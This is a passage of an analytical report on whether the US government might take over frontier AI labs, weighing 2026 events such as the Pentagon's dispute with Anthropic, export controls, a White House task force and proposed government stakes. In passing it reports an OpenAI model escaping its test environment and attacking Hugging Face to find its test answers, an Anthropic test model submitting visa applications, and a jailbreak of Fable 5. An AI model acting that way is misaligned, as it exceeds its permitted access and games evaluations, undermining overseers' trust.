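| *AI 2027* | Lab staff need security clearances | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | A plan to seize rivals' data centres | August 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | A joint committee helps run the lab | October 2027 | Not yet due |

The frightening demonstration has come from hacking. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. This resembles Aschenbrenner's example of an AI hacking critical systems by itself. The government had already restricted Fable 5, so officials were clearly worried about what such models could do.

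Aschenbrenner's prediction of a leak to China is harder to judge, because successful spying leaves no public record. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that called for much tighter security at the labs, stated that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all of them. If so, Aschenbrenner may well have been right, but the public discovery he thought might set off the project hasn't happened. The labs still seem vulnerable. In its summer update, the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, the level of protection that the scenario gave OpenBrain by mid-2026.

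Washington has shown some signs of moving toward a takeover. Congress's advisory commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, earlier than Aschenbrenner expected, and by 2026 officials were threatening to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But that dispute was over how the military could use Claude, not whether the state should build AGI, and Trump's June 2026 order kept testing voluntary. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essays in May 2026 and found that most of the technical predictions he examined had come true or were on course, but the political ones had done much worse. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, the democracies had formed no coalition, and the United States had loosened its export controls. Dubach called these findings provisional because several deadlines run to 2028 or later.

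Aschenbrenner predicted AI's capabilities well, but his forecast of a takeover also assumed that the government would react in proportion to them. So far the government has reacted less than he expected, although he always said that it would react late.

*AI 2027* made its clearest political error in predicting that China would merge its AI projects. Its summer update concedes that news of a merger would probably have emerged by then. The error also affects the American half of the story, because the White House tightens its hold on OpenBrain partly out of fear of a single Chinese effort. With less pressure from China, American officials have less reason to pick one company and direct it.

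The Pentagon expanded its dealings with a leading lab earlier than AI 2027 predicted, when OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply its models for classified networks. In the same week, the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic. Whether the prediction was correct depends on which company corresponds to OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading lab.

The government's quarrel with Anthropic fits neither forecast well. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both predicted that danger would bring officials and the leading lab closer together. In the scenario, the government considers using the Defense Production Act in August 2027 to help the leader at its rivals' expense. Officials threatened Anthropic with the act about a year and a half before that date, to make it accept their terms. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, credited it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* with predicting "something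 like the fight over Fable". That seems generous, because in the scenario OpenBrain and the White House get along well until the leak in October 2027, and their dispute is then about whether the model is secretly disobeying its makers.

The quarrel could make a takeover more or less likely. It shows that the government will use the force of law against a lab without waiting for an agreement, so a takeover needn't depend on the voluntary merger that Aschenbrenner never explained. But the government has less need to run a lab if, as the quarrel also shows, officials can hold back a model with an order.

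### What other staff want

Other people at the labs have mostly expressed preferences rather than predictions, and few of them want the US government to build AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that the world could not leave AI development "solely to private sector actors". He was asking governments to learn to test AI systems, which belongs on the lowest rung. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until October 2024, went further later that year. Like Hassabis, he described something he would like to see, a "CERN for AI" in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian programme.

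Clark also signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 28, 2026. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier labs, including those of Amodei, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the tools are meant for use if a slowdown becomes necessary.

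Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the signatories were basically saying the government should have the ability to slow AI down. In the quoted request, they ask only that the government help create the means to do so, and they leave open who would decide to use them. Even so, many people who build AI want the state to be able to restrain their employers. A government with that ability would control the speed of development, which is a large part of control over AGI, but the companies would still build it.

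Kokotajlo dislikes the outcome he forecast. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be terrible to have a few armies of AI geniuses under "a few CEOs, or maybe one president", and he ranks the concentration of power second among the dangers of superintelligence, after loss of control. Even the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* leaves the committee with power over everyone else. Concentration of power is also a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's plan. A single project might be safer from spies and less rushed, but whoever controlled it would have no rival with comparable AI to stop them.

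In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published its alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to stop AI from rapidly improving itself, and labs would have to publish their research so that companies in many countries could catch up. Each government would regulate its own companies, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040. The group gave something like this a 5 to 20 percent chance. Kokotajlo told Lawfare soon afterwards that he regretted having so little happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thought the United States should regulate its own labs first, and that this would make a deal easier.

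Some employees have openly resisted government direction. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to reject the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI on the first day it reported. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* later put the total at nearly 1,000, which is less than one percent of the two companies' employees. The letter is about military uses of AI, so it doesn't show what the signatories think of a government AGI project.

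Researchers' attitudes affect whether such a project could work. The one Aschenbrenner describes would need a few hundred of the best researchers to accept constant monitoring, work in a secure facility and have "reduced freedom to leave". The Defense Production Act can't make them do it, so a small number of refusals might matter more than the attitude of everyone else at Google. In *AI 2027*, staff protests save the chief executive's job. But OpenBrain also loses staff over security clearances in May 2027 without much harm, because AI does most of the research by then. If that is right, researchers who object to a takeover can do more to prevent one now than when it is most likely.

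## Did government pressure on the labs in 2026 change what their leaders say?

Government pressure in 2026 affected lab leaders' requests more than their predictions. Between February and October, US officials threatened to force Anthropic to change Claude, excluded the company from military work, and made it take its two best models offline for almost three weeks. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis then said more about how the state should control releases, but none of them seems to have given a new date or probability for a government takeover.

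### The Pentagon's demand

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The Pentagon already used Claude on classified networks, but Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets with no human involved. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to drop the limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion.

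Amodei refused on February 26. In a public reply, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the two safeguards.

He called the last two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. But an army can badly need a product and still distrust the company that makes it, and the government went on to behave as if both were true. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) says the Air Force wrote to many of the biggest military contractors in mid-July, ordering them to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month they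 heard that they could ignore the order for now. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems.

Officials carried out the first two threats. By March 3, Trump and Hegseth had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, designated the company a supply chain risk, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these measures. By July, Trump had still not used the Defense Production Act against an AI company.

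Amodei softened his tone after that, but not his position. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published on March 5, he kept both exceptions and announced that Anthropic would sue. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post, offered the military Claude at nominal cost while it found a replacement, and wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences". In both statements he accepted that military decisions belong to the military, but he didn't discuss who should build AGI in either.

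The dispute was about how a customer could use an existing product. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Hegseth did not ask for a say in what Anthropic trained next. The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to a claim over development, because an official who makes a company remove a model's safeguards is deciding how that model behaves.

Other technology companies were uneasy about the designation. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) quotes a March 4 letter from a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Without naming Anthropic, the association expressed concern about a designation "in response to a procurement dispute". OpenAI had taken its own Pentagon contract a few days earlier, so its membership in the group is weak evidence of what Altman thought. He made his remark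 about a government AGI project in the same week, while answering questions on X.

### How the courts have ruled

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in March and struck down one designation on August 27. She called the government's evidence "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found "unlawful retaliation".

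The federal appeals court in Washington, however, sided with the government on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and prevent contractors from using it in defense work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

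The majority read the law as covering the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing its job. Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter, because the judges thought the law was concerned with a company's actions and not its motives. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

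That reasoning could apply to any lab, since all of them shape their models through training. In February, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said that her company controlled how it trained its models and which requests they refused. Under the majority's reading, the same control could make OpenAI a supply chain risk if it objected to a lawful use. Judge Karen Henderson raised a similar problem in her dissent, writing that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A lab that wants military contracts would find it hard to refuse those demands, although it could give up the contracts.

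On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

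The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals court thought the government had excluded the company only for refusing a contract term. If Lin is right, other lab leaders have reason to be careful about criticizing the administration, so any praise they have given it since March is weaker evidence of what they think.

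### The June restriction

On June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that set up the voluntary testing process. Under the order, the NSA director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the process covers. The order does not change any agency's existing legal powers.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to turn both models off for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed online.

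Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, told ChinaTalk that Commerce had sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a private notice placing controls on these particular models. The letter's rule about foreigners inside the United States is a "deemed export" control, which treats giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it. McGuire said Biden officials had generally exempted new technologies from such rules because they worried about the effect on American business.

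An administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to weaknesses in the model, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic, however, wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and the company claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

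Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic might have refused to withdraw the model because it thought the flaw was trivial. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell how serious the danger was. But officials took a product away from what Anthropic called "hundreds of millions of people" without first making a case that the company could formally dispute.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he could bring the controls back if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

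The timing helps test whether Amodei was sincere. On June 10 he told ABC News that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and two days later it blocked Anthropic's. Anthropic repeated the request in its statement that evening, but said the power should come from a law and follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dropping the idea so soon would have been embarrassing, but he stood by it even though his company had just lost its best product to a government block.

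Amodei made his request before the restriction, so the restriction can't have caused it. The Pentagon dispute might have influenced him, but the reason he gave was Mythos's skill at hacking. Officials had just blacklisted his company, which would more naturally make a chief executive want them to have less power.

Altman's comments seemed to depend more on OpenAI's own situation. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed its full release. On June 26 Altman wrote on X, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." By July, with the wide release approved, he was praising the vetting. Officials may have improved the process in between, or he may have been happier once the model was out. Both comments were about the vetting itself, and he didn't predict where it would lead.

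Of the lab leaders, Hassabis reacted most clearly to the restriction, which he gave as a reason to set up his American standards body quickly. The restriction seems to have increased his urgency and made him more willing to start with one country, but he did not say he now expected governments to take over the labs.

Officials kept the new process fairly secret. In July, Fortune (2026) described it as "essentially a licensing regime", with officials apparently making up the rules as they went along. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August to clear up the confusion, but smaller labs were unhappy that the rules remained private.

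### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the administration tried a friendlier approach. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Brockman were among the executives who met Trump at the White House on September 29. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

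Zuckerberg said at the meeting that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and he stressed that the public needed to trust the technology. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding. Zuckerberg therefore had an obvious reason to show that the voluntary version was enough, so his remark resembles a bargaining statement and doesn't show what he expects the government to do next.

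Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It is a task force that makes policy, though its name sounds like a government AGI project. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had written the memorandum that Hegseth relied on to exclude Anthropic.

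Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter on October 15, giving it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Its deadline is in mid-February 2027. The group asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that Michael will build a system for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

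The next day, Michael told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep labs in line and that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael offered the June restriction as proof. He said Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. He also ruled out any discussion of the company's return to the Pentagon.

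The headline of The Information's original report, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, doesn't specify what cooperating means. It might mean reporting a break-in promptly, which most labs would accept, or agreeing to any lawful military use, which Anthropic had already refused.

Michael was also suspicious of labs that call for regulation. He described them as asking the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals wouldn't get there first. Critics who say the labs invite nationalization make a similar complaint.

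The task force doesn't seem to have changed what Altman asked for. He favored international inspectors in October and proposed limits on superintelligence in November, but he had supported some form of both since 2023. He told his staff about the idea of inspectors before The Information published Michael's threat, so he wasn't responding to the article.

### What staff asked for

Staff signed letters before and after the summer's events. In February, employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to reject the Pentagon's demands. In July, employees of several labs asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down.

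A copy of the signature list for *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), made on the day the July statement came out, contains 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Those who gave their names included Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

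Nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic, the only company whose models the government had taken off the market. The government had allowed them back four weeks earlier. Amodei and other Anthropic founders also signed, which made it easy for their employees to do the same. Even so, hundreds of employees were still willing to ask the government for help after that experience.

Both letters supported more restraint on AI, although one opposed a government demand and the other called for government involvement. In February, the Pentagon wanted to remove two limits, while the tools in the July statement would make new limits possible. Lab employees may therefore care less about whether the state or the company is in charge than about which is more willing to restrain AI.

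### New forecasts or new questions?

People discussed a takeover more openly after the Pentagon dispute in February, but that doesn't mean lab leaders thought it had become more likely. Altman brought it up because he sensed that people asking him about the Pentagon deal were worried about nationalization. Two months later, Emily Chang asked Amodei directly why the government wouldn't take over his company. Both men might have said nothing about it all year if they had been asked different questions.

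The best evidence of a changed forecast would be one person's answers to a similar question before and after the pressure began, and Amodei comes closest to providing that. In August 2023 he expected governments to be substantially involved within five years, and he didn't want to hand a model to whoever was in office. In April 2026, after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, he still thought the government should be more involved and still opposed a takeover.

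This test doesn't work for Altman, because he had made no clear forecast about a government project before February, when he called one unlikely. He tied that forecast to "the current trajectory". The June restriction and the new task force have arguably changed that trajectory, but he doesn't seem to have updated his answer.

A leader who already expected the state to get involved could consider the events important and still have little reason to change their forecast. This probably describes Amodei, whose 2023 forecast had two years left and already seemed fairly accurate.

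### How close did the state come to a takeover?

The table places each event on the ladder of state control, from required testing on rung 1 to an international project on rung 7.

| Event in 2026 | Nearest rung | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act threat, February | 3 | Trump had not used the act against an AI company by July |
| Supply-chain designations, March | None | One court struck one down and another upheld the other |
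| Executive order on testing, June | 1, but voluntary | Labs can share models before release |
| Export restriction on Anthropic, June | 2 | Commerce lifted it after 18 days, with conditions |
| White House accord, September | Below 1 | Companies promise to check themselves |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | 1 | The group has until February 2027 |
| Michael's export-control threat, October | 2 | A warning to all the labs |

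The government made its most intrusive threat in February, and its new task force is mainly asking for information, so the pressure has not escalated steadily. The supply-chain designations also suggest that the government isn't seeking a takeover, since a government that wanted to run Anthropic probably wouldn't order its own contractors to remove Claude.

The June restriction amounted to soft nationalization for 18 days, because officials decided who could use Anthropic's best models. Officials still have some of that power, because the conditions for lifting the restriction cover future models and Lutnick can restore the controls. But no official told Anthropic what to train or took part in managing the company.

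Export controls could still affect development through a lab's employees. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the two models, and labs now rely on their best models to help build the next ones. A similar order that lasted a year might seriously damage a lab's research as well as its sales. This makes Michael's threat more serious than the loss of a military contract.

The government's power over the labs is still mainly a power to stop them from doing things. Officials can offer to lift an order in return for concessions, as they did in June, but they depend on the lab to build anything they want built. A government AGI project would need its own budget, computing power and researchers, or authority over a lab's, and none of the year's measures provided either.

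## What do the companies' proposals, share offers and filings imply?

In their policy papers, OpenAI and Anthropic ask for much less than a government takeover, and some of their proposals would give governments less reason to attempt one. OpenAI has suggested a voluntary partnership, a public wealth fund and possibly a small government shareholding. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors to expect its founders to stay in control. Neither company appears to have published a plan to hand AGI development to a state.

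These documents commit the companies to very different degrees. A policy paper barely commits a company, which can publish an idea and then lobby against a bill that contains it. A share structure is binding until someone changes it. A prospectus, the document a company gives investors before a share sale, doesn't commit the company to any policy, but investors can sue if it misleads them. Executives therefore have more reason to be careful in a prospectus than in an interview, although a prospectus only has to cover what matters to investors.

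### OpenAI's requests

In March 2025 OpenAI responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan by proposing that the federal government and the labs cooperate voluntarily on security. Participating labs would get a single point of contact in Washington and protection from state AI laws. OpenAI also asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted work, export rules that would spread American AI abroad, and faster government purchasing.

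Voluntary cooperation is below the lowest rung of the ladder because a lab can decline it. The submission is consistent with Altman's Senate testimony two months later, when he opposed prior approval, but not with his 2023 testimony there, when he proposed a licensing agency.

In one request, OpenAI offered to help build special models for national security, trained on classified data, and expected that agencies would probably need to keep the weights on their own premises. This would have given officials more lasting access, because a government that holds a model's weights can keep using it after the supplier objects. OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon gives officials less, because the models stay in the cloud. Neither arrangement lets officials decide what OpenAI builds for anyone else.

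OpenAI was more ambitious a year later, writing in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as the world moves toward superintelligence. The 13-page paper came out in April and was mostly about the economy. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists its proposals for a public wealth fund, welfare programs that respond quickly to job losses, and faster construction of the electricity grid. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence* also lists taxes on robots and a four-day week.

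The wealth fund would give every citizen a financial stake, including people who have no investments. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains the reasoning: if AI does more of the work, more of the income will go to whoever owns the AI, so ownership needs to be spread more widely. Whether the fund would amount to a public shareholding in the labs depends on what it bought and how it voted its shares. A fund with a small holding in every large American company would have almost no influence over OpenAI.

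The paper's proposals on control are modest. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had accused OpenAI of intimidation, nevertheless told Fortune that the paper was a real improvement and praised its ideas on auditing, incident reporting and government limits on certain uses of AI. Audits and incident reports are on the first rung if they are compulsory. Limits on use restrict what customers and agencies can do with a model, but the lab still decides what to train.

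Other readers doubted that OpenAI would act on any of it. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called the paper cover for "regulatory nihilism", arguing that changes this large won't happen without political effort. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) treated it as advertising. OpenAI's political conduct gives these doubts some support. Its president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. The paper is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept from a legislature.

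### Guarantees and public data centres

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government might "backstop" the borrowing that pays for AI chips. She soon withdrew the word. Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions.

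With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lenders if the borrower can't, so they charge less interest. A guarantee can also lead to state ownership, since a government that has to pay a company's debts can demand shares in return. Altman avoided that possibility by turning down guarantees, whether or not he had it in mind.

OpenAI had asked the White House for other kinds of help in a letter ten days before Altman's post. It proposed extending a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and using grants, loans or loan guarantees to help the manufacturers that supply the electricity grid. Altman's denial was accurate, because a tax credit isn't a guarantee and any loans or guarantees would have gone to other companies. But someone who read only the denial would have underestimated how much public support OpenAI wanted.

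In the same post he suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure. They would keep the profits and "get to decide how to use" the computing power, and he thought a national reserve of it made a lot of sense. This could help a government AGI project more than anything else OpenAI has proposed, because it would supply the computing power. Renting the chips to the labs would hardly change who develops AGI, but a government that kept them for its own models would have the beginnings of a rival lab. Altman didn't say which he had in mind, and he didn't mention AGI in that part of the post.

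### Anthropic's request

Amodei set out Anthropic's position on June 10, 2026, in the essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" and an accompanying framework. Under his proposal, outside testers would have to examine frontier models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. He compared this with the rules for cars, airplanes and drugs. Axios quotes him as saying that if a model fails, its release should be "blocked or reversed".

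This is a request for the first two rungs of the ladder, and it goes further than either of OpenAI's papers. The word "reversed" matters because it would let officials withdraw a model that people were already using. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export law to do almost exactly that to Fable 5.

A rule about releases doesn't suit automated AI research well, because a lab can use a model for that research without ever releasing it. Testers looking for this ability would therefore need access to unreleased models. Amodei wrote that more aggressive regulation might be needed if AI became more of a threat, but he didn't say how far that regulation should go.

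Anthropic also proposed ways to protect people from losing income to AI, including wage insurance, tax incentives and capital accounts, which would give individuals assets of their own. None of these would make the government a shareholder in Anthropic.

Amodei's written proposals agree well with his interviews, where he argues that companies and governments should check each other. The framework gives officials real power over Anthropic, since blocking one model can cost a lab a great deal of money, but it leaves the company to decide what to build.

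### What would five percent buy?

In July 2026 the press reported that OpenAI was considering giving the US government five percent of the company. According to Moon, Altman's idea was that the other leading AI companies would do the same, and that the shares would go to sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds. In *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, Chivers (2026) thought the idea might improve relations with the Trump administration and head off a public backlash.

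Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion that spring, so five percent was worth $42.6 billion, about $125 for each person in the United States, or roughly what the federal government spends in two days. According to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026), Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its share sale, which would make five percent worth $70 billion.

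To spend that money, the government would have to sell the shares or wait for dividends, the part of its profits that a company pays to shareholders. Anthropic is not planning to pay any, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The gift would not cost OpenAI any cash. It could create about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones and give them to the government. Everyone else would then own a slightly smaller part of the company, so an investor with 10 percent would end up with 9.5 percent.

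In a company where each share has one vote, five percent of the shares brings five percent of the votes. AI companies often give outside shareholders less than that:

- At OpenAI, a nonprofit holds 26 percent of the stock but appoints the entire board. A government with five percent would choose no directors.
- At Anthropic, a company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes. If the ordinary shares split the rest evenly, five percent of them would carry about 2.5 percent of the vote, and the founders could still outvote everyone else combined.
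- At Meta, Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of the stock and controls 61 percent of the votes. On the same assumption, five percent of the stock would carry about 2.2 percent.

So a five percent stake would make the government a passive investor unless the shares came with special rights. The stake might even make the government a weaker regulator. If the government held $70 billion of Anthropic shares and blocked a model, and the share price fell by a tenth, the public would lose $7 billion. Officials would also have a reason to favor the companies the government partly owned over smaller rivals. Chivers says Amodei has proposed taxing AI companies to pay for a universal basic income. Such a tax would raise money every year without giving the government shares to protect, though the revenue would still depend on the companies doing well.

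Senator Bernie Sanders has called for partly nationalizing the industry, with a 50 percent government stake, board seats, and dividends for the public. At the same valuations, half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion and half of Anthropic $700 billion. In an ordinary company, a shareholder with half the votes can block any proposal but can't pass one alone. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes, so the founders could still outvote the government unless Congress also changed the share structure.

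The board positions might therefore matter more than the percentage. If the government appointed most of the directors, it could replace the chief executive, decide what the company trained and start paying dividends, which would be close to full nationalization. If it appointed only one or two, it would see confidential plans and could argue against them, but the other directors could outvote it.

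The table places each proposal on the ladder of state control.

| Proposal | Date | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a voluntary partnership with the federal government | March 2025 | Below 1 |
| Altman: state-owned computing infrastructure | November 2025 | None by itself |
| OpenAI: audits, incident reports and a public wealth fund | April 2026 | 1, possibly 4 |
| Anthropic: compulsory testing and a power to block releases | June 2026 | 1 and 2 |
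| Altman: a five percent public stake | July 2026 | 4, with little control |
| Sanders: a 50 percent stake and board positions | By July 2026 | 4 to 6 |

### How to read a risk factor

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the form US companies file before they first sell shares to the public. The public version, which appeared on October 26, has a long section of "risk factors", the events that could make the shares lose value.

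US securities rules require a company to describe the significant risks of buying its shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission in the filing, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Lawyers include risks that they consider very unlikely, because adding a warning is almost free and leaving one out could cost billions. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn about changes in government policy, especially if they have government contracts.

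A warning in an S-1 is therefore weak evidence of how likely the event is. Anthropic's risk factors are also unusually long and even include human extinction. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

The details can still be informative, particularly about the past. Federal appeals judges have allowed investors to sue Alphabet and Facebook over warnings that described a problem as hypothetical when it had already happened. A careful company therefore says when a risk has already occurred. Anthropic, for example, wrote that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from powerful politicians.

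### What Anthropic told investors about the government

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its views on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible forms: investigations, rules enforced against Anthropic but not its rivals, worse treatment in government contracts, and visa problems for its staff. The company didn't name Trump, and it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

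The filing also covers Anthropic's current disputes with Washington, including the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and the White House's process for checking models before release. The most relevant to a takeover is the possible return of the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed in June. Anthropic submitted its first draft eleven days before that order, so this warning reflects the company's experience since then. Stanciuc's list doesn't include an order under the Defense Production Act.

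Anthropic presents most of these as commercial problems. For example, it warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. During the June restriction, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk", and argued that anyone investing in such powerful technology should have seen government intervention coming.

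Accounts of the filing differ on whether it covers a seizure of the company. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) puts "possible nationalization" in a heading about the company's political risks. Two weeks later, Porcaro wrote that the S-1 "may be missing" the risk that the US government would try to take control. Both could be right if Anthropic mentioned nationalization in general terms but not the specific kind of seizure that worries Porcaro. A general mention in such a long list would mean that the lawyers thought the possibility worth including, but it wouldn't show that Amodei expects it.

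### Taking control without buying the company

Porcaro's worry comes from the way Anthropic separates control from ownership. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board will come from one special share, Class T, and the founders' company's majority of the votes will come from another, Class F. Neither share carries any claim on Anthropic's profits or assets.

His argument has five steps:

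1. The US Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation".
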